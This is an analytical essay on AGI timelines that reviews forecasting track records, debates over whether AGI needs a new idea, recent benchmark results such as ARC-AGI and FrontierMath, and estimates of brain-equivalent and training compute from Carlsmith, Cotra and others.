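Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This one result doesn't show that the forecasters were bad, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen.

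Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said that something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also marks his own predictions for the end of 2026 as too slow. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the expert panel behind the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence similarly found that few people five years ago predicted where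 AI would be today.

Forecasts can also be too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped write and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about a year and a half in reality. They estimated that this would move the scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power slows. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but an error of 25 to 35% is small compared with the disagreements in the AI Impacts survey.

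The experts' dates for the Olympiad were too late. Their dates for AGI may be too late as well, but the older record is a reason for caution about that inference. Simon and his colleagues had also just seen machines do things that had recently seemed impossible, such as prove theorems in logic, and Simon wrongly expected everything else to follow within twenty years. A forecaster can expect a machine to pass a particular test later than it does and still overestimate what passing it means for the rest of human work.

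The surprises of the past two years have done little to settle when AGI will arrive, judging by forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions. The site's median date for the first general AI system was 2031 in April 2025, according to Fors Connolly and colleagues, and October 2032 in July 2026, according to its list of questions. Both forecasts put AGI roughly six years away, even though AI had progressed faster in the meantime than most people expected. The date may have moved back partly because the question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so faster progress in software isn't enough. The people who answer also change over time.

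## Whether AGI needs a new idea

The second claim of the common view is that AGI needs a breakthrough. The usual argument for it has three steps:

1. Systems built with current methods lack certain abilities that a general intelligence must have.
2. Larger systems and more training data won't supply those abilities.
3. So AGI has to wait until somebody has a new idea.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the first two. Engineers also improve AI by connecting known parts in better ways, for instance by giving a model a search engine or a folder to keep notes in. An ability that scale won't supply might still come from that kind of work, which most people wouldn't call a breakthrough.

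Sarma and colleagues treat the dispute over whether scale is enough or new approaches are needed as one of the three main disagreements behind AGI forecasts. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will come.

### The missing abilities

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, asked 24 experienced researchers to review the field and published their report in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Its well-known list of gaps in current AI includes continuous learning, memory for events, long-term planning and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Critics of current methods often add learning from a few examples.

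Continuous learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A translator who joins a firm that makes lifts picks up the firm's vocabulary, so her hundredth manual is better than her first. A model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) don't change, however many manuals it translates. The firm can give the model a glossary, but a glossary contains only what somebody thought to write down. Developers could keep training the model on each new manual, but the same weights also store its other skills, and changing them to suit lift manuals tends to damage those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have worked on it since the late 1980s.

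The case of Henry Molaison showed that memory for events is separate from the ability to learn skills. After brain surgery in 1953 he couldn't form new memories of events, yet he got better at tracing a star in a mirror, each time believing he had never tried it before. AI systems have roughly the reverse problem. They can store and search a record of every conversation, but keeping the record doesn't make them more skilled. Searching also differs from remembering. A buyer who meets a supplier again may suddenly recall that the supplier lied about a delivery two years ago. A system with a record of the lie would find it only if something prompted it to search.

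Long-term planning is hard because the parts of a plan depend on each other. Someone organising a conference needs a rough idea of the audience before booking a hall, needs the hall before inviting speakers, and has to redo half the plan if the main speaker cancels. This gap has probably narrowed the most since the AAAI panel reported. The 1,000 agents that built an operating system in eight days must have planned a good deal. But planning mistakes are easier to catch in software, because an agent can test each part within seconds, while a conference organiser doesn't find out whether the hall is big enough until the day of the event.

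Causal understanding is knowing what would happen if somebody changed something. Hospital records might show that patients who get more visits from doctors are more likely to die. A system that learned only this pattern might recommend fewer visits, whereas a person would realise that the sickest patients get the most visits. The AAAI panel argues in its chapter on robots that systems which passively take in text or video usually learn which things occur together, while systems that act can test what causes what. The panel adds that a body is one way to get this ability but isn't strictly necessary. An AI agent that writes software also acts, since it can change a line, run the program and see what breaks. The objection is therefore weaker against the agents of 2026 than against the chatbots of 2023, at least for causes inside a computer.

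Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped invent the neural networks used in computer vision, often uses driving to illustrate learning from few examples. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

### What more scale supplies

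The second step of the argument is harder to judge, because nobody has a theory of which abilities appear at which size. There is a formula for something simpler. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting the next word, $L$, falls smoothly as the computing power used in training, $C$, goes up:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

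Here $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. Halving the error takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing power.

Both sides use this result. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling works but treats the shrinking gains as a bottleneck, and recommends more work on systems of agents instead of one ever-larger model. That is an argument against relying on scale alone, though building systems of agents is arguably just more engineering rather than a new idea.

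People who expect more from scale can reply that average error is a poor guide to what a model can do. Most words in a set of company accounts are easy to guess, but the total is hard to guess without adding up the column. A model that learned to add would make only slightly fewer errors on average, but it would be far more useful to an accountant. *Position* quotes a 2022 DeepMind paper claiming that an agent able to do a large number of tasks "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". It also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that chatbots had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Position* argues in response that very few researchers are completely satisfied with any single model, even for coding.

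Predictions about what scaling can't achieve have a mixed record. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots could correctly answer a question about what happens to the object. LeCun could reply that a chatbot can give the right answer without understanding tables, but then it is hard to say what a system would have to do to show that it understands them.

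### How many researchers expect a breakthrough

AAAI also surveyed its community while the panel was working, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (the wording is from The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, 2025). Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. So the companies that train the largest models can't have had much weight in the result.

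The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the figure is based on about 150 to 260 people. Those who chose the AGI questions might also have had strong opinions about AGI.

The question was about scaling, but some reports describe it too narrowly or too broadly. zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes it as being about adding computing power and data to current models. IBM's *Beyond big models* concludes that most of the researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough. The original wording doesn't specify whether a new training technique would count as scaling, a current approach or something else.

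The Cybernews poll included a more direct question about a breakthrough. Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents thought AGI requires a fundamental discovery, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. With only 103 respondents, the poll can't establish whether most AI researchers think a discovery is needed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence requires a breakthrough, so a fair number of respondents must think current methods could reach human level but not superintelligence.

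The two surveys' figures, 76% and 52.4%, are not directly comparable because the questions differed. A researcher who thinks AGI needs scale plus a lot of clever engineering could tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to be enough and tell Cybernews that no fundamental discovery is needed. The samples also differed, with 53% of AAAI's respondents in North America and 43.7% of Cybernews's in Europe. Some researchers may also have changed their minds, since AAAI's respondents answered before the agents of 2026 existed.

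### Why needing a breakthrough doesn't mean AGI is far off

As the overlap in the Cybernews poll showed, some researchers think AGI needs a new discovery but still expect it soon. A few of them may even think that someone has already made the discovery. Although 23 people said that AGI exists, only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three of the 23 didn't say that current methods are enough.

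Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a clearer example. At Davos in January 2026 he said that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026), and he has said they lack abilities such as long-term memory. But in 2025 he put AGI only five to ten years away. He expects researchers to develop the missing abilities fairly soon, perhaps partly because his company employs many of the people working on them.

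More often, people treat the gaps as a reason to expect a long wait. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (2026), a blog post about the AAAI report, says AGI "still feels a long way off" because AI gets impressive benchmark results but fails at basic common sense. But estimating a date from such gaps requires some idea of how many discoveries are missing and how often researchers make them.

Suppose that the field has an idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, about once every four years, at random times. The chance of at least $k$ such ideas in the next five years is then

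$$P(N \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-1.25}\,1.25^{\,j}}{j!}$$

where 1.25 is the average number of ideas in five years. This gives 71% for one idea, 36% for two and 13% for three. The rate is made up, and researchers could have several important ideas without finding the one that AGI needs. But the example shows how much depends on the number. Someone who thinks AGI is one idea away should take a date around 2030 seriously, while someone who thinks it is five ideas away has good reason to expect a much longer wait.

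No representative survey seems to have asked the public whether AGI needs a breakthrough. The American and Swedish surveys asked whether and when AGI would come, but not how. Most people may have no opinion, since the question makes little sense to someone who doesn't know what the current methods are.

### What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet think is missing

LeCun is probably the best-known critic of large language models. In September 2026, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had just called for slower AI development. Amodei thinks that AI has started to speed up its own development, so they disagree about the technology as well as the danger.

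LeCun supports his case with some arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet and comes to 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second:

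$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

By the age of four, a child has taken in as much raw data by eye as the largest models take in as text. LeCun rounds both amounts to 100 terabytes and concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The arithmetic is right, but raw bytes are a bad measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of LeCun's 115 terabytes and still become generally intelligent, although they explore the world by touch and movement. LeCun could also be right about text, but his conclusion may not apply to the systems companies are building, because the leading models now also learn from images and from trying things out on a computer.

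His calculation also complicates the example of the teenage driver. By LeCun's figures, a 17-year-old has gained an enormous amount of experience from years of watching the world before she starts her few hours of driving practice. She may learn quickly mainly because of what she already knows, which could mean that AI needs different data more than a different way of learning.

LeCun agrees that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, and he thinks this is because those subjects involve predictable sequences. His examples of failure are mostly physical, such as driving and household robots. His argument is therefore stronger against definitions of AGI that cover every task, like HLMI, than against the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel. That definition leaves out physical tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to drive. His argument would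 also apply to desk work if that work often depends on physical understanding, as when an insurer's assessor looks at photographs of a flooded kitchen and works out which damage was there before the flood.

LeCun proposes "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. His version is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Given a video of a glass sliding off a table, a video generator has to predict every pixel of the next moment, including the position of each splinter. JEPA instead predicts a summary of what happens, such as a broken glass on the floor, and can ignore details that nobody could predict. LeCun published the idea in 2022 and now runs a company, AMI Labs, to develop it. He would therefore benefit financially if language models reached their limit, just as Amodei would if they kept improving.

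JEPA is still a large neural network that learns from data. If it led to AGI, LeCun would say AGI had needed a new idea, but someone who defines current methods more broadly could disagree.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on cases too different from their training data, and that AI should combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

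François Chollet, a software engineer, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it has. A chess program that has played a billion games isn't intelligent by this definition, however well it plays. He favours systems that search for a short program to explain what they see. The three critics agree that something is missing but propose quite different remedies, which is a reason to be a little less confident in each one. All three may still be right that something is missing.

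### How AI did on tests of new problems

Chollet also created a test of his theory, called ARC-AGI. In the original version, from 2019, and in ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, the system has to discover the rules and the goal of small games by playing them without instructions. People find these tasks fairly easy, whereas FrontierMath, a maths test from the research group Epoch AI, is very hard for them. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research problems that can take specialists weeks.

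| Test | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two FrontierMath scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same error rate, and the early models had really solved every faulty problem, their score would have been about 47%. A more serious complaint is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath to be created and has access to many of the problems. Still, after that score Astra solved the only problem in the set that no AI had solved before, and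 Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems.

These results are evidence against the view that current methods can't reason. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, told IBM after the survey came out that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". That was a fair description in early 2025 but would be hard to defend for mathematics now.

The ARC results are harder to interpret. AI scored near zero on each version at first, although it was doing well on the version before. This suggests that companies made their models better at one kind of puzzle without giving them the general ability to learn new ones. Companies can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train their models on them, which counts against a system under Chollet's definition. On the other hand, AI has improved faster on each version. It took about five years to do well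 on the first, 11 months on the second, and under six months to get past 60% on the third. If models were only memorising types of puzzle, it's a bit surprising that they need less and less time for types that Chollet's team designed to be unfamiliar.

There is also a dispute about GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The score varies with the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model each new screen, passes on the model's moves, and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model. It got 62.7%, the score in the table, with a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model can still see.

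OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation considers 62.7% the score to compare with other models' scores, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The technology site The Next Web sided with the foundation in a headline that attributed OpenAI's score to a harness, not the model.

The foundation is right to rank companies under the same rules, but the 99.9% may be more interesting for the question of whether AGI needs a new idea. The 37-point difference came from better handling of what the model had already seen. That is a form of memory, which current methods are said to lack, and here engineering made up for the lack. The result means less if OpenAI tuned those features to this kind of game. The games are also short, so a system that remembers everything useful about one of them could still be unable to remember two years of dealings with a supplier.

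None of these tests covers learning on the job over months. OpenAI and its rivals also publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders don't know how much of the improvement in scores came from scale, from practice on similar problems, or from some technique that would count as a new idea.

### Whether reasoning models were the new idea

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long piece of working before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and a program checks each attempt. In its simplest form, the change to the weights $\theta$ after each attempt is

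$$\Delta\theta \propto (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is what the model wrote, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave to writing that, $r$ is the reward (say, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and $b$ is the average reward. An attempt that did better than average becomes more likely. If the model usually fails a problem, one success changes the weights a lot, whereas a success on an easy problem changes them little.

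There is a good case that this was a new idea. GPT-3 scored 0% on the original ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, o3, OpenAI's second-generation reasoning model, reached 75.7%. Chollet, who had long predicted that scaling up language models wouldn't solve his test, called it a genuine breakthrough. On this account, the sceptics of 2023 were right that scale alone wasn't enough and that a new idea was needed.

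The argument against calling this a breakthrough is that none of the parts were new. The formula above dates from 1992, and researchers had been asking language models to write out their working since about 2022. OpenAI combined these parts on a large scale. But one could also call the transformer a combination of older parts, and almost everybody counts it as a breakthrough.

Marcus has another interpretation. In a 2025 post, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that newer models do better partly because they write and run computer programs, which are symbolic, while they work. He has a point, since a model that uses a calculator isn't doing the sum with its neural network. But if this is the hybrid he had asked for, the companies he had criticised built it quite easily.

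The common view has a problem whether or not reasoning models were a breakthrough. If they were, the field got the breakthrough it needed within two years of ChatGPT, which makes it harder to assume that the next will take decades. If they were ordinary engineering, then ordinary engineering produced abilities that many experts thought were out of reach. The best reply is that the remaining gaps are harder to close. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but it's much less clear how to reward a model for handling an unhappy client well over three years.

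AI may also help to find the missing idea, and then the past rate of discoveries would be a poor guide to how long that will take. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts this. In a paper that IT之家 mentions, he argues that language models can't replace human genius because they can't make the creative leap, and that they need to simulate a physical environment to develop an intuition for it. An AI that solves every problem in FrontierMath doesn't prove him wrong, since human mathematicians chose the problems and knew that each had an answer.

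### What would count against the claim

Strictly speaking, only building AGI without a new idea would refute the claim that AGI needs one. Even then, people could argue about whether the last improvement before it was a new idea. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which techniques count as current, such as training on text and images, reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and software for notes and tools. They would also have to name something that no system made with those techniques alone will ever do.

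A good test would be a job that the developers hadn't prepared the model for. Suppose a company used such a system in its purchasing department for a year, and nobody retrained it or rewrote its instructions. If it made fewer mistakes in December than in January, as a new employee would, that would be strong evidence that notes and searches can substitute for continuous learning. If it made the same kinds of mistakes all year, and so did its successors with ten times the computing power, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

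By Chollet's own standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 showed in March 2026 that people still could. The next test to watch will be a new kind of puzzle that doesn't exist yet. If the best models do well on it in its first week, that would suggest they can now learn unfamiliar things in general. If they start near zero again, the companies will probably close the gap within months, but sceptics will still be able to ask why the models needed that extra work.

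## Whether AGI needs a computing breakthrough

Some people who say that AGI needs a breakthrough probably have a new kind of computer in mind. They could mean any of three things:

- Today's computers are too weak to do what a brain does.
- Today's computers are powerful enough, but AGI would cost too much to run.
- AGI needs a different kind of machine, such as a quantum computer or a chip that works more like a brain.

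### Whether today's computers are powerful enough

Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, but the human brain is a rough guide because it already does what AGI is supposed to do. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

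His main method starts from the brain's parts. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. Suppose a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal at one synapse. The low and high estimates are then

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s} \qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

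Another method starts with the computation machines use to imitate one part of the brain, such as the part that handles vision, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain can't erase more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that either.

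Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for AGI, given the right software, and puts the chance that it would need more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s below 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low numbers.

A current chip is already fast enough to match his middle estimate. The blog post *Slowdown After 2028* gives the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chip as $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so matching a brain would take

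$$\frac{10^{15}}{2.5 \times 10^{15}} = 0.4\ \text{chips}$$

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100s, older Nvidia chips that each run at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

| If matching a brain takes | Blackwell chips per brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ FLOP/s | 0.004 | 150 million |
| $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 0.4 | 1.5 million |
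| $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | 40 | 15,000 |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP/s | 400,000 | 1.5 |

Besides calculating quickly, a computer has to store and move information, and Carlsmith notes that this often limits AI and brain simulations. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. A Blackwell chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so that would take about 50,000 chips. An AI system might need far less memory, because it doesn't have to copy a brain synapse by synapse.

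It is therefore hard to argue that today's computers are too weak to run AGI if somebody had the right program, but they may still be too weak to produce that program.

### How much computing it would take to train AGI

Training a system takes much more computing than using it once. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network needs about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many.

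In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, the kind that would at least match the Industrial Revolution. Her method is known as *biological anchors* and has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the brain does per second, using Carlsmith's work.
2. Estimate the total number of operations needed to train a system on that scale. Cotra used several comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight, which produced a range of totals with a probability for each.
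3. Forecast the price of computing, improvements in algorithms and the most that anyone would spend on one training run. These give the largest run that somebody could afford in each year.

If $R$ is the computing that training requires and $A(t)$ is the most that anybody can afford in year $t$, the chance that training is affordable by then is

$$P(\text{affordable by } t) = P(R \le A(t))$$

One of the lowest anchors is the learning a person does while growing up. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s does $10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24}$ operations in that time. The highest anchor is all the computing that animals' nervous systems did over evolution, which Cotra put at about $10^{41}$ operations.

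Companies have already passed the childhood anchor. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times as many as a person needs by this estimate, yet Grok 4 isn't AGI. Perhaps current methods learn much less from each operation than a child does, or perhaps evolution gives the child a head start that the anchor leaves out. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large as Grok 4's training run. Because the range is so wide, the forecast depends heavily on the weights given to the anchors, which Cotra had to choose by judgement.

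It also depends on the economic forecasts in the third step. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Cotra's figures with superforecasters' answers from the institute's 2022 tournament. They kept her estimates of the computing needed for training.

| Training is affordable by | Cotra's inputs (2020) | Superforecasters' inputs (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
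| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The new inputs more than halved the chance for 2050, although the assumptions about the brain stayed the same. Those inputs may be out of date, because the superforecasters gave their last answers in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

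The superforecasters also didn't seem to believe what their inputs implied. The method gave about a 35% chance by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly about transformative AI by that year, their median answer was 3.8%. The direct question defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, a demanding test that could explain much of the difference.

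Cotra didn't treat her result as a plain forecast either. She expected her probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays even if somebody could afford the computing. She expected them to be too low for dates several decades away, because researchers would probably have found another approach by then.

### Whether AGI would cost too much to run

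In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, argued that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human costs. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

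| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
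| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.46 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.004$$

The resulting probability is 0.4%. Getting running costs low enough is the least likely step, but treating it as certain would raise the probability only to 2.5%. Removing the requirement for robots, so that AGI has to do only desk work, would raise the original 0.4% to about 0.7%.

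An obvious objection is that the steps aren't independent. If AI could learn any job faster than a person by 2038, for example, thousands of copies could work on cheaper chips and better robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this in principle. Multiplying is correct for connected events as long as each probability takes account of the steps before it:

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{10}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_{10} \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_9)$$

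They said, for instance, that they had assumed chip factories and power plants would be built much faster than they would otherwise expect. This is hard to do well, because few people have a clear picture of a world in which researchers have already invented AGI. It's easy to picture today's world instead and give a probability that is too low.

Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all ten steps happen, which equals the chance of AGI by 2043 only if every step is necessary. But very efficient software could make up for expensive chips, and a war could delay AGI by three years without pushing it past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that a war wouldn't make AGI by 2043 impossible. Paul Christiano, a critic of their argument, replied that in that case he didn't understand what event the 70% referred to.

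Christiano illustrated the point about compensation with five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. Their total has a 50% chance of being above average, but all five are above average only 1 time in 32. He later withdrew part of this criticism because the essay does consider software that is far more efficient than a brain.

The cost step now looks too pessimistic. It required hardware and software together to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At a factor of 9 a year, a 100,000-fold fall takes a little over five years. Even at a factor of three, it takes less than eleven, which would have met a deadline twenty years away.

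A weakness of this comparison is that Epoch AI's figures are for things models could already do. Once a model has reached a given test score, developers can often train a much smaller one to match it, but no model has yet reached the level Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind. The newest systems also tend to use more computing per task, since they work for hours and may run as hundreds of copies.

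Prices also depend on demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which could keep prices up for a while. Better software adds some capacity. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while the computing power of its chips grew by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

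### Quantum computers and brain-like chips

Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can do every calculation that any other computer, including a quantum computer, can do. A different kind of machine could therefore make AGI faster or cheaper, but it could make AGI possible only if brains do something that no computer can calculate.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human mathematical understanding isn't a calculation that a computer could perform, and later proposed that it depends on quantum effects inside nerve cells. Most researchers in the field reject this. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would die out within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, whereas a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Even if Penrose is right, a quantum computer wouldn't help, because it can't solve uncomputable problems either, and his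 argument would require physics that nobody has discovered yet.

Quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones at some jobs, such as factoring very large numbers and simulating molecules. Their advantage in searching is smaller. To find one item in an unsorted list of $N$, an ordinary computer may have to check all $N$, while a quantum computer needs about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, or roughly a thousand for a list of a million.

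Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers, and nobody has shown that a quantum computer would do this faster at a useful scale. A quantum computer would also have to take in trillions of words of training data, which is slow. Hadshar reports that some teams in the 2022 tournament mentioned quantum computing, but they saw it as a possible source of extra computing power that might bring AGI sooner, rather than as a requirement for AGI.

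A better argument for brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips is that brains use very little energy. Epoch AI puts the largest data centres at nearly a gigawatt. Spread over 1.5 million H100s, that is about 670 watts for each $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, or more than 30 times what a brain uses if Carlsmith's middle estimate is right. Part of the reason is that a brain stores memories where it uses them, while an ordinary computer spends time and energy moving data between memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips try to avoid this.

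But at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 670 watts costs only about seven cents an hour. Even if matching a brain takes $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the electricity would cost less than seven dollars an hour. The chips cost considerably more. Brain-like hardware could become very useful if electricity runs short, but the energy argument doesn't show that AGI needs it.

### How long computing can keep growing

The computing power used to train the best language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold each year, while each dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that computing power grows about 5.2-fold each year ($3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$).

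Spending on computing can't keep rising at its current pace for long. Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year, and three more years of that would take it from $40 billion to about $2.5 trillion, roughly a twelfth of the American economy. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

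Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of new AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year, so the largest training run takes up about twice as large a share of the world's chips each year. If the largest run used 2% of the world's chips today, the largest run in five years would need 64%. AI companies still have some room to increase their share, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

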